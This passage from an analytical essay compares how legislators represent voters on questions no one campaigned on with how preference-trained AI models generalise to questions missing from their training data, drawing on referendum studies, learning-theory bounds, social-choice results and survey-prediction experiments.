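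The same rough method gives a very different result for assisted dying. *How (and when) does party matter?* (2025) describes decades of sustained public support for legalisation, during which Parliament repeatedly voted against it. If most constituencies shared the national view in 2015, only 26% of the MPs who voted that year voted as their constituents would have. By June 2025 the share had risen to a little over half. MPs still divided by party in the later vote. Conservatives opposed the bill by 92 to 20, while Liberal Democrats supported it by 56 to 15, according to The Independent.

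### Does it matter whether anyone campaigned on the issue?

The studies that match roll calls with referendums do not record whether candidates raised an issue before the election, so they cannot show how often legislators vote as their constituents would on issues that were not raised. A law in Matsusaka's sample might have been central to someone's campaign or might have first come up a year after the election, and the main figures combine both kinds.

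The British same-sex marriage vote is an exception, since Hanretty and colleagues checked the manifestos and found that they had left the bill out. They also looked at a free vote in May 2013 on a motion regretting that the government had not planned a bill for a referendum on EU membership. A Conservative backbencher was 10.6 percentage points more likely to support the motion if disapproval of EU membership in the constituency was 58.4% instead of the average 51.6%. The connection between votes and local opinion was about as strong on same-sex marriage. So there is no sign that MPs followed local opinion less closely on the bill missing from the manifestos, though two votes are far too few to settle the matter.

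Even same-sex marriage was a question people had been asked. YouGov began polling on it months before MPs voted, and MPs could read the results. The issue's absence from a manifesto shows only that voters had no party promise on it to consider when they chose their MP.

Media attention is the most obvious substitute for a record of what candidates campaigned on. Matsusaka checked whether each law had appeared on the front page of the state's leading newspaper, on an inside page, or not at all. Compared with laws that got no coverage, congruence was 16.9 percentage points higher for front-page laws and 10.7 points higher for inside-page laws. This would suggest that representatives match their constituents' views much less often on issues that get little public attention.

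When Matsusaka compared each legislator's votes on different laws, however, the front-page advantage fell to 4.6 points and the inside-page advantage disappeared. Much of the original difference therefore seems to have come from which legislators voted on the well-publicised laws. The 4.6-point advantage is not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with anything from a disadvantage of about 3 points to an advantage of about 12. The comparison also loses about a quarter of the votes because it excludes legislators who voted on only one of the laws.

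News coverage of a law is a poor measure of how much candidates campaigned on it. Newspapers may put a law on the front page because nobody expected it, and may ignore one that a candidate promised repeatedly. Publicity also makes public opinion easier for legislators to read and makes them more afraid of ignoring it.

Another possible substitute is how one-sided the result was, since legislators may be able to tell what voters think when most of them agree. In the Swiss senate, a yes majority in the canton raised a senator's chance of voting yes by 11.1 points when the result was clear and by only 0.4 points when it was close. But people can agree overwhelmingly about something no candidate has mentioned, so the difference is mainly evidence about how hard it is to guess voters' opinions.

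A direct test would take fairly little work. Researchers could search the manifestos, advertisements and candidate questionnaires from the elections before each of Matsusaka's 33 laws and mark which laws had come up. They could then compare how often the same legislators voted as their constituents would on the laws that had come up and on those that hadn't. With only 33 laws, the test would reliably detect only a large difference, so it would be better to include the Swiss votes as well. Until someone does this, the evidence doesn't show whether legislators represent people worse on issues missing from campaigns or just as well.

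### Voters who follow their representative

All of these congruence figures rest on the assumption that voters' opinions are independent of what their representative thinks. Giger and colleagues thought it unlikely that voters were copying their legislators, since most Americans don't know how their state legislator voted. A recent Swiss study gives more reason to worry that voters do copy them.

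Kläy, Eichenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Makers as Decision-Shapers*, looked at 263 Swiss referendums between 1996 and 2026. For each canton, they found the candidate who narrowly won a seat in the lower house and the one who narrowly lost. They kept the 1,366 cases in which those two candidates took opposite sides on a proposal later put to a referendum. The losers never voted in parliament, so the researchers inferred their positions from their parties'. Luck nearly decides which candidate wins an election that close, so cantons where the proposal's supporter narrowly won should otherwise resemble those where its opponent did.

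Where the supporter was elected, the yes share in the referendum was about 8.7 percentage points higher. Turnout did not change, which suggests that some voters switched sides. In a canton at the sample's average of 47.4% yes, that increase would produce a 56.1% majority. Either candidate would then appear congruent after winning, because the canton would vote no if the opponent won and yes if the supporter won.

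The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The estimate ranges from about 21 points with only the closest races to 5.6 points with a much wider set. It applies to close races between candidates who disagreed, so it does not measure how much of the overall congruence in Switzerland comes from voters following politicians. Before a referendum, Swiss newspapers often report how individual legislators voted. Voters in American states hear less about this, so legislators may influence them less.

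The effect was concentrated on proposals that people told pollsters were hard to understand. On easier ones, Kläy and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero. They take this as a sign that voters look to politicians for guidance when they lack other information. The effect was also stronger on proposals that people considered important, which fits this explanation less well, since one would expect voters to have made more effort to inform themselves about those.

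The constructivists' problem with voters' later agreement therefore arises in practice, at least on complicated proposals. Unasked questions will often be complicated, such as those about the detailed safeguards in an assisted dying bill. To find out whether a legislator or a chatbot had anticipated what people would think, a researcher would have to collect people's answers before they learned the legislator's or chatbot's position.

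## Does sharing voters' ideology or background help on new issues?

Voters can't know which questions will come up during a legislator's term, but they can choose someone who shares their general outlook or has lived much as they have, and hope that this person will react to new questions as they would. Matsusaka found that legislators seldom side with their district when it votes against their own ideology, which suggests that a shared outlook helps only up to a point. European surveys give a better idea of where it fails, because they record the views of both parties and voters on many issues at once.

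### Close on left and right, further apart on the issues

Voters have a good practical reason to choose parties by outlook. In *Public Opinion Dynamics in the Netherlands*, van der Brug and van Elsas (2024) suppose that a Dutch voter cares strongly about only two decisions a year. Over a four-year parliament, those eight decisions allow 256 combinations of yes and no, more than the Dutch parliament has seats, so no party system could offer a party for each. But if opinions on all eight follow from a position on a left-right scale, a handful of parties is enough, and voters can predict what a party will do about an issue that hasn't come up yet.

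Parties match their voters well on the left-right scale. In *Party representation across multiple issue dimensions*, Dalton used surveys from the 2009 European Parliament elections to compare the candidates of 130 parties in 24 countries with those parties' supporters. The average left-right positions of candidates and supporters had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.66 for cultural issues such as immigration and criminal sentences, 0.64 for economic issues, and 0.57 for gender issues such as abortion and same-sex marriage.

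By this measure, parties did no worse on culture than on the economy. But candidates and supporters were further apart on culture, where the average gap was 0.70 points on five-point scales, compared with 0.60 for gender and 0.45 for the economy.

Dalton also found that parties close to their supporters on the left-right scale were hardly more likely to be close to them on the issues. The size of the left-right gap correlated at 0.14 with the size of the gap on culture, 0.03 with the gap on the economy and 0.02 with the gap on gender. Noise may partly explain these low correlations, since Dalton included parties with as few as two candidates in the survey, and random errors in the gaps would push the correlations towards zero. Still, how well a party matches its voters on the left-right scale is a very poor guide to how well it matches them on abortion.

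Thomassen (2012) reached a similar conclusion about the Netherlands in *The blind corner of political representation*. Elections there seemed to fail to connect a large part of the electorate with representatives who shared their views on specific issues, because those issues had little to do with left and right. The voters in the "blind corner" are left-wing on the economy and right-wing on culture, and van der Brug and van Elsas note that no Dutch party clearly offers this combination. These voters have to choose a party they agree with on one and accept its position on the other. If a new question involves both, such as whether recent immigrants should get a new kind of benefit, even the party they voted for may be a poor guide to what they think.

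Two other studies broadly agree. *European Parliament elections and political representation* (2012) finds good representation on the left-right dimension and weaker representation on culture and European integration, though it draws on the same 2009 surveys as Dalton. *Harmony and dissonance* (Popp, 2024) applies Dalton's design to voting advice websites, which ask people for their opinions and suggest a party. Across about 889,000 responses from 2009 and 414,000 from 2014, the correlation between parties and their supporters was roughly 0.5 on culture and on the economy and just under 0.4 on gender. Users of these websites are younger, better educated and more interested in politics than most voters.

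Same-sex marriage is an exception to the pattern in Popp's results. The correlation on that issue alone was 0.85 in 2009 and 0.82 in 2014, among the highest for any issue. So parties can match their voters very closely on an issue that isn't about economic left and right.

Campaigning may explain such exceptions. *Congruence between Voters and Parties*, by Costello, Toshkov and colleagues, compared 34 parties with more than 120,000 users of voting advice websites on 111 issues in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden. Parties tended to be closer to their own voters on the issues they emphasised in the campaign. The researchers argue that a party attracts people who agree with it on the issues it talks about, while few voters know its positions on the rest. Their evidence suggested that parties changing their supporters' minds was not the main cause.

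This suggests, indirectly, that parties represent voters less well on issues missing from campaigns, a question the studies of American and Swiss referendums left open. But experts had picked all 111 issues because they already mattered in politics, so the comparison is between issues a party talked about a lot and issues it talked about less. On a question nobody has raised, no voter can have chosen a party for its position, so only a shared general outlook could lead them to agree.

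When an issue is new, voters' ideology may not predict their opinions on it at all. In 1994, Dutch voters' opinions on European integration were unrelated to where they placed themselves from left to right. By 2021 the correlation was above 0.4, with opposition mostly on the right. Opinions on euthanasia were almost as closely tied to left and right as opinions on income redistribution in 1989, but by 2021 the link was weak. Van der Brug and van Elsas explain that voters' opinions on a new issue tend to line up with left and right once clearly left-wing or right-wing parties take it up. A researcher who waits years to check a representative's guess about voters' opinions may therefore overestimate how well ideology predicts opinions on new issues, because the two have aligned in the meantime.

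### How loosely people's opinions hang together

A voter's outlook is a weak guide to her opinion on a new issue partly because it is a weak guide to her opinions on old ones. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, measured how weak. They used a survey that put the same 13 policy questions to Americans in January and February 2014. Of the 1,137 people who took part in the first round, 513 also took part in the second. The researchers modelled the position behind each answer as a sum of three parts:

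$$Y^*_{ijt} = \beta_j\theta_i + \nu_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here *θ* is person *i*'s place on a single ideological scale, and *β* is how strongly question *j* depends on it. The second part, *ν*, is the person's idiosyncratic opinion on that question, which stays the same in both rounds but doesn't follow from their other opinions. The last part, *ε*, is whatever changed between the rounds. Each part's share is its variance divided by the total variance.

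On average, ideology accounted for 14% of the variation in people's answers, idiosyncrasy for 42% and instability for 45% (figures are rounded). Immigration was the most idiosyncratic issue. People answered questions about it fairly consistently, so they had opinions, but their views on other issues barely predicted those opinions. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, was the most ideological issue, and answers about labour unions were the least stable.

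If we leave out the unstable part, ideology accounts for about a quarter of what remains (14 out of 56). This gives a correlation of 0.5, the square root of a quarter, between a person's ideology and their settled opinion on a typical issue. If opinions follow the bell curves that the model assumes, and the public is evenly divided, the chance of naming the right side from ideology alone is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.5)}{\pi} = \frac{2}{3}$$

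A coin toss would be right half the time. When Lauderdale and colleagues allowed for a second ideological scale, ideology's share of all variation rose to 24%, which raises the two-thirds figure to about 73%.

On the questions that both groups answered, ideology accounted for 55% of the variation in state legislators' opinions and 15% in citizens'. A legislator's position on one issue is therefore a much better guide to their other positions than a constituent's is. Legislators will often misjudge voters if they assume that voters combine positions the same way legislators do.

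The exact shares depend on how the survey asked its questions. When Lauderdale and colleagues reduced each set of answers to left of current policy, current policy or right of it, ideology's share rose to 20%, which may be the more relevant figure for a yes-or-no vote. With only two survey rounds, they also couldn't tell instability from real changes of mind. All 13 issues were prominent, and they expect ideology and idiosyncrasy to matter less, and instability more, on less familiar ones. If so, a representative has even less basis for predicting voters' views on a truly new question.

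Evidence from Britain is similar. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2026), a book that uses repeated surveys of the same people, finds that idiosyncratic opinions are widespread there and affect how people vote. This is a more hopeful picture than Converse's, but it makes the representative's job harder, because voters have real opinions that a representative can misjudge.

However, representatives usually speak for groups, and within a large group many idiosyncrasies cancel out. For example, one left-wing voter may want stricter immigration rules than her other views would suggest, while another wants looser ones. This helps explain why Dalton found such close matches between the average positions of parties and their supporters. Idiosyncrasies don't cancel out when most of a group shares them, as in Matsusaka's minimum wage example.

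### The case for shared circumstances

If outlook is such a weak guide, voters might do better to choose someone whose life resembles theirs. Mansbridge makes a qualified version of this argument in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women? A Contingent "Yes"*. One condition for her "yes" is that interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that an issue hasn't been on the agenda for long, candidates haven't taken positions on it, and parties haven't organised around it. An issue like this is very close to an unasked question.

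Under those conditions, Mansbridge argues, party labels and campaign statements are poor clues to what a representative will do, and voters can do better by choosing someone who shares the experiences that seem likely to matter. In 1981, when the Illinois legislature was about to vote on the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equal rights for women, Mansbridge asked legislators how they knew what their constituents thought. One rural member replied that his constituents felt the way he did because they had grown up and worked the same way, though he may have been wrong about them.

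Mansbridge's best example is from the US Senate in 1993. Jesse Helms had used an amendment to an unrelated bill to try to renew the United Daughters of the Confederacy's patent on a design that included the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator at the time, objected and persuaded enough colleagues to change their votes that the amendment was defeated. The flag had not been an active political issue in Illinois, her state, and Mansbridge is confident that she had never campaigned on it. Fear of the voters can't explain why she acted either, since the amendment would have passed unnoticed if she had kept quiet. Mansbridge attributes her objection to a sensibility formed by experience, which her voters could have recognised when they elected her.

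Moseley-Braun contributed by noticing the problem and arguing about it, while her vote was only one of a hundred. Mansbridge therefore expects shared experience to help mostly with deliberation and much less with counting votes.

Shared background may also make it easier to go back and ask people what they want. Mansbridge cites Claudine Gay's finding that Black Americans are more likely to contact their representative if the representative is Black. When Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study for women, she found no such difference. Partly for this reason, Mansbridge suspects that communication barriers between men and women are lower than those between races.

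Mansbridge also describes evidence that legislators do not necessarily act for the groups they belong to. In the early 1970s, New Hampshire had more women legislators than any other state, but most did not see themselves as acting for women. The job paid $200 a year and drew many older homemakers with little interest in a political career. The political scientist Carol Swain concluded that electing more Black members of Congress would not necessarily do more for Black people's tangible interests.

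### Women and men in the Swiss parliament

Researchers can use Swiss referendums to test whether legislators vote more like the groups whose characteristics they share. *The (Ir-)Relevance of Demographic Characteristics for Substantive Representation* (Kläy, Portmann and colleagues, 2026) compares 54,792 votes by 927 legislators with the results of 270 referendums between 1992 and 2025. It uses surveys of 1,000 to 3,000 people after each referendum to estimate how most women, most men and several other groups voted. For urban and rural voters, it uses official results from each municipality.

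The table gives the percentage of votes in which legislators agreed with the majority of each group.

| Group of voters | Legislators from the same group | Other legislators |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 64.7% | 64.8% |
| Men | 68.9% | 64.5% |
| Over 50 | 67.7% | 64.0% |
| 50 and under | 64.9% | 66.3% |
| With a degree | 68.5% | 63.8% |
| Without a degree | 65.7% | 65.3% |
| Urban | 65.5% | 67.9% |
| Rural | 66.2% | 62.1% |
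| Left | 89.0% | 42.8% |
| Centre | 81.5% | 57.9% |
| Right | 81.2% | 49.2% |

Female legislators matched women voters no more often than male legislators did. Legislators who were men, older, graduates or rural seem to have matched voters like themselves slightly more often, but these advantages disappeared when the researchers compared legislators from the same political wing and canton on the same referendum. The advantage of sharing a political orientation was still 31 to 38 percentage points after similar adjustments.

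Part of this contrast comes from how little the demographic groups disagreed. Women's and men's yes votes differed by an average of 5.9 percentage points, compared with 38.4 for left-wing and right-wing voters. If women and men want the same thing, a legislator who matches one group also matches the other. Kläy and colleagues therefore looked separately at referendums where the majorities of two groups took opposite sides, and again found no systematic advantage from sharing a characteristic.

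The researchers mention an exception from their own 2025 study of 47,527 votes on 234 referendums. They measured responsiveness, meaning whether female legislators' votes shifted more than male legislators' when women voters were more in favour. Over all subjects they did not, after allowing for what each party had recommended. But on the 102 referendums about social policy, a 10-point rise in women's support raised a female legislator's chance of voting yes by 2.3 points more than it raised a male legislator's. By comparison, a 10-point rise in support across the whole constituency raised any legislator's chance by 6.2 points. Female legislators were also more responsive to women in the 20 referendums where most women and most men took opposite sides. When the researchers measured congruence instead and allowed for party, they could no longer find a clear difference.

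Sharing voters' gender seems to help a little on social policy, where women's and men's experiences may differ most, but not noticeably elsewhere. The 2026 study also found that female legislators represented women somewhat better if they had served more than two terms or weren't running again. These legislators may have been freer to follow their own experience, but with so many comparisons, a few differences would turn up by chance.

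How much this counts against Mansbridge depends on what kind of issue a Swiss referendum is about. Kläy and colleagues argue that shared characteristics should matter most on such visible proposals. Mansbridge's argument implies the opposite, because she expects shared experience to help when party is a poor clue, and by the final vote the Swiss parties have taken positions that make party an excellent one. Her evidence on communication also makes gender a weaker test than race would be. The Swiss results are strong evidence against the idea that female representatives generally vote more like female voters, but they provide little evidence about cases like the flag. As Kläy and colleagues acknowledge, they don't measure who puts issues on the agenda or changes minds in debate.

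Their categories are also very broad. A nurse and a banker may both be women over 50 with degrees, but a new rule on night shifts would affect only the nurse. All the legislators had above-median incomes, so the researchers couldn't test whether being poor makes a legislator vote more like poor people. In the Netherlands, *Ideological congruence and socio-economic inequality* finds that MPs' political views are much closer to those of richer and better-educated citizens. The Swiss differences were small by comparison: legislators matched the majority of higher-income voters 67.4% of the time and the majority of lower-income voters 64.9% of the time. But the Dutch study compares general political views, while the Swiss one compares votes on particular proposals, so both results could be right.

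### A hypothesis about models

A value-trained model shares no life circumstances with anyone, though its training text contains many accounts of people's circumstances. It may be better able to learn a general outlook. If a model trained on a group's judgments mainly learns that the group is fairly left-wing or cares a lot about personal freedom, its answers to new questions should be wrong most often where the group's view departs from that outlook. This hypothesis comes from research on voters and parties, none of which tested a model.

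Van der Brug and van Elsas, two specialists in Dutch public opinion, assumed that left-wing voters in the Netherlands would be keener on lowering the retirement age, but in 2021 right-wing voters were slightly more in favour. A model using only voters' left-right positions would probably have made the same mistake.

Part of the hypothesis is true by definition, because a guess based only on someone's outlook has to be wrong when their opinion doesn't fit that outlook. Researchers still need to find out whether models guess this way. A model might instead learn much finer patterns than any left-right scale captures, including the unusual combination of views in Thomassen's blind corner. In that case, its mistakes should be spread more evenly across questions.

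A high average score would not show that a model can predict when a group will depart from its usual outlook. If the group follows that outlook on eight questions out of ten, a model that predicts from the outlook alone can score 80% and still get the other two wrong. Researchers would have to score the two kinds of question separately. Even then, the test would use questions somebody had already written down, so it would not show whether a model can notice that something routine raises a question, as Moseley-Braun did with a patent renewal.

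## What does learning theory promise about questions outside the sample?

Learning theory is the mathematics of when a rule that fits some cases will also fit others. Its standard guarantee covers questions nobody has asked, provided they come from the same source as the sampled ones. It doesn't cover a new kind of question, no matter how many answers to the old kind are collected. Extending the guarantee requires an extra assumption about how the new questions relate to the old ones.

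### A guarantee for representatives

The decision procedure in Qiu's framework takes as input only a random sample of person-issue pairs, with the issues drawn from a distribution *D* that favours important ones. It uses this sample to choose one policy from a limited set. A policy is a list of positions, one for each issue.

On yes-or-no issues, a policy's score is the share of people who agree with it, averaged over issues:

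$$U(C) = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim D}\big[\text{share of people who agree with policy } C \text{ on issue } i\big]$$

Calculating this score would require asking everyone every question. Qiu's version of majority vote instead picks the policy that matches the most sampled answers.

With enough policies to choose from, some will match the sample by luck, and majority vote favours those. Qiu compares this to candidates who tailor their message to a few flagship issues, so that voters have to watch more debates to find out who broadly agrees with them. The theorem limits how much luck can matter. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every available policy's match with the sample is within *ε* of its true score, as long as the number of sampled answers *n* satisfies

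$$n \ge \frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\, d \left( \ln d + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} \right)$$

Here *d* is the VC dimension of the set of policies and *c* is a constant that Qiu doesn't specify. The winning policy then scores at most 2*ε* below the best available policy, because its match on the sample may be *ε* too high and the best policy's may be *ε* too low.

### VC dimension

The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension measures how flexible the set of policies is. It is the largest number of issues on which the available policies include every possible combination of yes and no answers.

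The Dutch voter's eight decisions allow 256 combinations of answers. If a party existed for every combination, the VC dimension would be 8. If instead every party sits on a left-right scale, and each decision divides the scale at one point into a yes side and a no side, then two decisions divide it into three stretches. The parties can therefore offer at most three of the four possible pairs of answers to those decisions, so the VC dimension is only 1, however many decisions there are.

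Suppose the VC dimension is 10, and we want an error of at most 0.05 with a failure probability of 0.05. The formula gives

$$n \ge c \times 400 \times 10 \times (2.30 + 3.00 + 3.00) \approx 33{,}000\,c$$

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a standard bound with explicit constants. Solving it for the same case gives about 192,000 answers, which would make *c* nearly 6.

A reward model that computes a weighted sum of 4,096 features has a VC dimension of 4,096, for which Qiu's formula gives about 23 million times *c*. These are worst-case figures, and learners often do well with far less. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained a reward model of this general kind on 10,000 comparisons. It agreed with a separate reward model on 82% of test comparisons from the same dataset.

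Learning from a less flexible set of policies takes fewer answers, but the result is only guaranteed to be close to the best policy in that set. That policy may still represent people poorly, just as even the best party may be a poor match for the Dutch voters in Thomassen's blind corner.

### What an average can hide

The guarantee is about average agreement, which is different from congruence. Suppose the public splits 55 to 45 on every issue. A policy that always takes the majority side scores 0.55, and one that always takes the minority side scores 0.45. With an *ε* of 0.05, the winning policy may score 0.10 less than the best, so the guarantee allows a representative to take the minority side on every issue. If opinion instead divides three to one, as it did on assisted dying, taking the minority side on an issue scores 0.50 less, so the guarantee allows a representative to do so on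 up to a fifth of issues.

Rare issues escape more easily. Suppose a class of issues makes up 1 in 1,000 questions. The probability that 1,000 random samples miss it entirely is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

When a class of questions makes up one in every 1,000, it takes about 3,000 random samples to have a 95% chance of including even one question from it. A sample of 33,000 would contain about 33 of them, but a policy that got them all wrong would lose at most 0.001 from its average score. Getting the same guarantee for the rare class on its own would take 33,000 times *c* answers from that class, or about 33 million times *c* random answers overall. A chatbot that answers a billion questions would answer about a million from this class.

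Weighting the distribution by importance can give a rare but important class more weight, but only if somebody knows in advance that the class is important. It would not have helped with the Confederate flag patent, which looked like routine business until Moseley-Braun objected.

Qiu also assumes that people are randomly assigned the questions they answer. In much real preference data, users write the questions themselves and then judge the answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also like detailed, technical replies. A model trained on their judgments has no data on whether other people would want the same replies to those questions.

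Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested three reward models on data from two simulated groups of judges, one concerned with helpfulness and the other with harmlessness. When each group judged only its own type of prompt, all three models did well on new prompts of that type. But when they had to predict a group's judgments on the other group's prompts, their accuracy was just below 55%, barely better than chance. Accuracy improved as the two groups judged more of the same types of prompt.

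### Two rules that fit the same answers

Suppose annotators have answered thousands of questions about the end of life, all about either refusing treatment or doctors acting without consent. Two rules fit their answers equally well. Under the choice rule, doctors must do whatever a competent patient decides. Under the no-killing rule, doctors must stop treatment when a competent patient says so, but must never act to end a life.

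| Question | Choice rule | No-killing rule |
|---|---|---|
| May a patient refuse a blood transfusion? | Yes | Yes |
| May a patient stop dialysis? | Yes | Yes |
| May a doctor give a lethal drug to a patient who hasn't asked for it? | No | No |
| May a doctor give a lethal drug to a patient who asks for it? | Yes | No |

Only the last question is missing from the data, and it is the only one on which the rules disagree. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between the two rules after seeing the data are

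$$\frac{P(\text{choice} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{no killing} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{choice})}{P(\text{no killing})} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{choice})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{no killing})}$$

Both rules give the same answer to every sampled question, so the last fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. Adding more questions about dialysis, however many, wouldn't change them either. This remains true if annotators sometimes make mistakes, as long as mistakes are equally likely under both rules.

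The model will still answer the new question. Which rule it follows depends on things other than these annotators' answers, such as its earlier training and the patterns it learns most easily. Researchers can investigate these influences only by experiment.

One answer to the new question would be far more useful than a million about dialysis. If nine in ten annotator answers match the public's rule, one "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of the choice rule by nine. But getting that answer requires asking the question, so the question would no longer be outside the sample.

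### Assumptions that could decide between them

If nobody can ask the new questions, a developer has to assume something about how they relate to the old ones. The developer might assume that a few underlying features determine people's judgments and that the data contain every combination of those features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that a learner can then predict judgments on texts nobody has seen, if it can identify the features and the judges don't differ systematically from one type of text to another. This assumption fails in the end-of-life example because the data contain no case in which the patient asks for their life to be ended and the doctor acts to end it.

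Even imperfect correlation between features in training lowers accuracy on new cases where those features diverge. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built preferences that gave a quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three-quarters to following instructions. They varied the correlation between the two in training, then tested the models on cases where they diverged. At a correlation of 0.6, accuracy was 68% on familiar cases and 60% on the new ones. That correlation is realistic, since it was 0.63 in the full original dataset. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) likewise reports reward models that did well on familiar data but failed to transfer to other preference datasets.

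A different assumption is that the new questions do appear in the training data, only less often. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that the average error in a reward model's scores after a shift is at most its typical (root-mean-square) training error multiplied by a coverage factor. If our rare class grows from 1 in 1,000 training questions to 1 in 10 questions from users, and nothing else changes, the factor is

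$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1^2}{0.001} + \frac{0.9^2}{0.999}} \approx 3.3$$

A training error of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, could then rise to 0.16. If the class grows to half of all questions, the factor is about 16 and the limit on the error rises to 0.79, which is almost useless. If the class never appeared in training, the factor is infinite.

Pukdee and colleagues measure the link between old and new questions differently. For every pair of scoring rules that a model could learn, they divide how far the two rules differ on the training comparisons by how far they differ on the test questions. They call the lowest such ratio connectivity, and their upper limit on the error grows as connectivity falls. Our two end-of-life rules differ only on the new question, so their ratio is zero and the result puts no limit on the error.

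Connectivity is useful because a developer can calculate it before anyone has given an opinion on the new questions. Pukdee and colleagues tried it on four preference datasets, using a test set of general requests. Two safety-focused datasets had low connectivity to the test set, and reward models trained on them scored 74% and 75%. A model trained on the dataset with the highest connectivity scored 78%. The 82% mentioned earlier came from training on the same dataset as the test set. That dataset had lower connectivity but clearer differences between answers. Four datasets are too few to show how well the measure would work elsewhere.

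Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, start from the point that learning carries over to new data only if the old and new data are similar in some way, and study which similarities are enough. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the range of possible cases grows. In some settings, they found, most of those examples can be unlabelled new cases, which for a developer would be user questions that no annotator has answered.

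### Declining to answer

A learner that is allowed to abstain needs much weaker assumptions. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee that holds even if an adversary chooses the new questions. Its learner makes few errors on those questions and rarely abstains on questions like those in the sample, provided that the possible rules have a finite VC dimension and the learner sees the new questions before answering any of them. The second condition is unavoidable, according to *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021).

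In the end-of-life example, such a learner could answer the questions about dialysis and abstain on the request for a lethal drug. However, the guarantee doesn't limit how often it abstains on new kinds of question, which are the ones that matter here. A chatbot also receives its questions one at a time. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies that harder setting and extends a known lower limit on errors to more flexible sets of rules. This limit grows with the square root of the number of questions.

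A representative's abstention also has consequences. A chatbot can set out both sides and leave the user to decide, but if Parliament declines to decide on assisted dying, the ban stays in force.

### Combining people who disagree

So far, the difficulty has been predicting what people would say. On issues with three or more possible outcomes, a representative also has to combine conflicting rankings, and more data doesn't remove that problem. Qiu adapts Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from around 1950 about procedures that see everyone's full ranking, to procedures that see only a sample. Qiu sets three conditions, each of which must hold with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows:

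- If everyone prefers A to B, the procedure doesn't choose a policy that ranks B above A when an otherwise identical policy ranks A above B.
- How the procedure ranks A against B depends only on how people rank A against B.
- Unless people are evenly split between A and B, the procedure settles on one ranking of the two.

If policies can combine rankings freely, no procedure meets all three conditions for every possible population. (Arrow's further condition, that no single person dictates the result, holds automatically because the procedure treats people as interchangeable.)

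A second theorem covers restricted sets of policies. Qiu calls the order "A above B" privileged if swapping A and B in any available policy that ranks B above A yields another available policy. The three conditions are again incompatible whenever privileged orders form a cycle through at least three outcomes of one issue. This includes any issue with three or more outcomes that policies can rank in any order, however they rank outcomes on other issues. Without such a cycle, the three conditions are compatible for at least some sets of policies.

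Standard reward training does not meet the second condition. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a Bradley-Terry model fitted with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to a random alternative.

Suppose the question is who should approve each request for an assisted death. 55% of people rank an expert panel first, a judge second and two doctors third. The other 45% rank the judge first, the two doctors second and the panel third. If the data compare only the panel and the judge, the panel wins by 55 to 45. If the data also include the two doctors, the judge wins, with an average of 72.5% support across its two comparisons (45% against the panel and 100% against the two doctors), while the panel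 averages 55%. The winner therefore depends on which alternatives the developer included, even though nobody has changed their mind and nobody's first choice is the two doctors.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, because it concerns rankings and reward training produces continuous scores. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) acknowledges this but argues that any way of combining different preferences still involves a value choice. Developers can make that choice openly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), for example, derives training methods that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group. This requires people's preferences to depend linearly on a fixed set of features.

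The kind of data also limits which choices are possible. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per person, an indifferent public looks the same as one split evenly between two passionate camps. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart.

Halpern and colleagues also describe a conflict between fitting the sample and generalizing beyond it. To score answers nobody has compared, a reward model has to use the same limited set of weights for every answer. Researchers have proved that this restriction can lead the fitted model to score B above A even when every annotator prefers A to B. This can happen even if the training data include every annotator's preference between every pair of answers.

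## How well do models predict answers to questions missing from their data?

Researchers can't use learning theory to predict how well a model will do on a new kind of question without making an assumption that may be false, so they have to test the model. They can take a survey in which people answered thousands of questions, hide some from the model, and compare its predictions with the real answers.

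### Fifty years of American opinion

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, predicted missing answers in the General Social Survey, which has tracked Americans' opinions since 1972. Their data cover answers from 68,846 people to 3,699 questions over 33 rounds, the last in 2021. They reduced every answer to one of two options, such as agree or disagree, so their system did not predict how strongly people felt.

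The system represents each question, respondent and year as a list of 50 numbers. To produce a question's numbers, a language model called Alpaca-7B processes its wording and a small trainable layer condenses the result. The numbers for respondents and years start out random and are adjusted during training to help predict the answers, so people who answer alike tend to end up with similar numbers. Further layers combine the three lists into a probability that the person would agree with the question in that year. Because a question's numbers depend only on its wording, the system can make predictions about questions that nobody in its training data answered.

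Kim and Lee tested the model on three tasks. First they hid individual answers at random, as if people had skipped a question. Then they hid every answer to a question in a particular year, but left in the answers from other years. Finally they removed a tenth of the questions altogether. They call this last task "unasked opinion prediction", although people had been asked these questions and their answers were held out.

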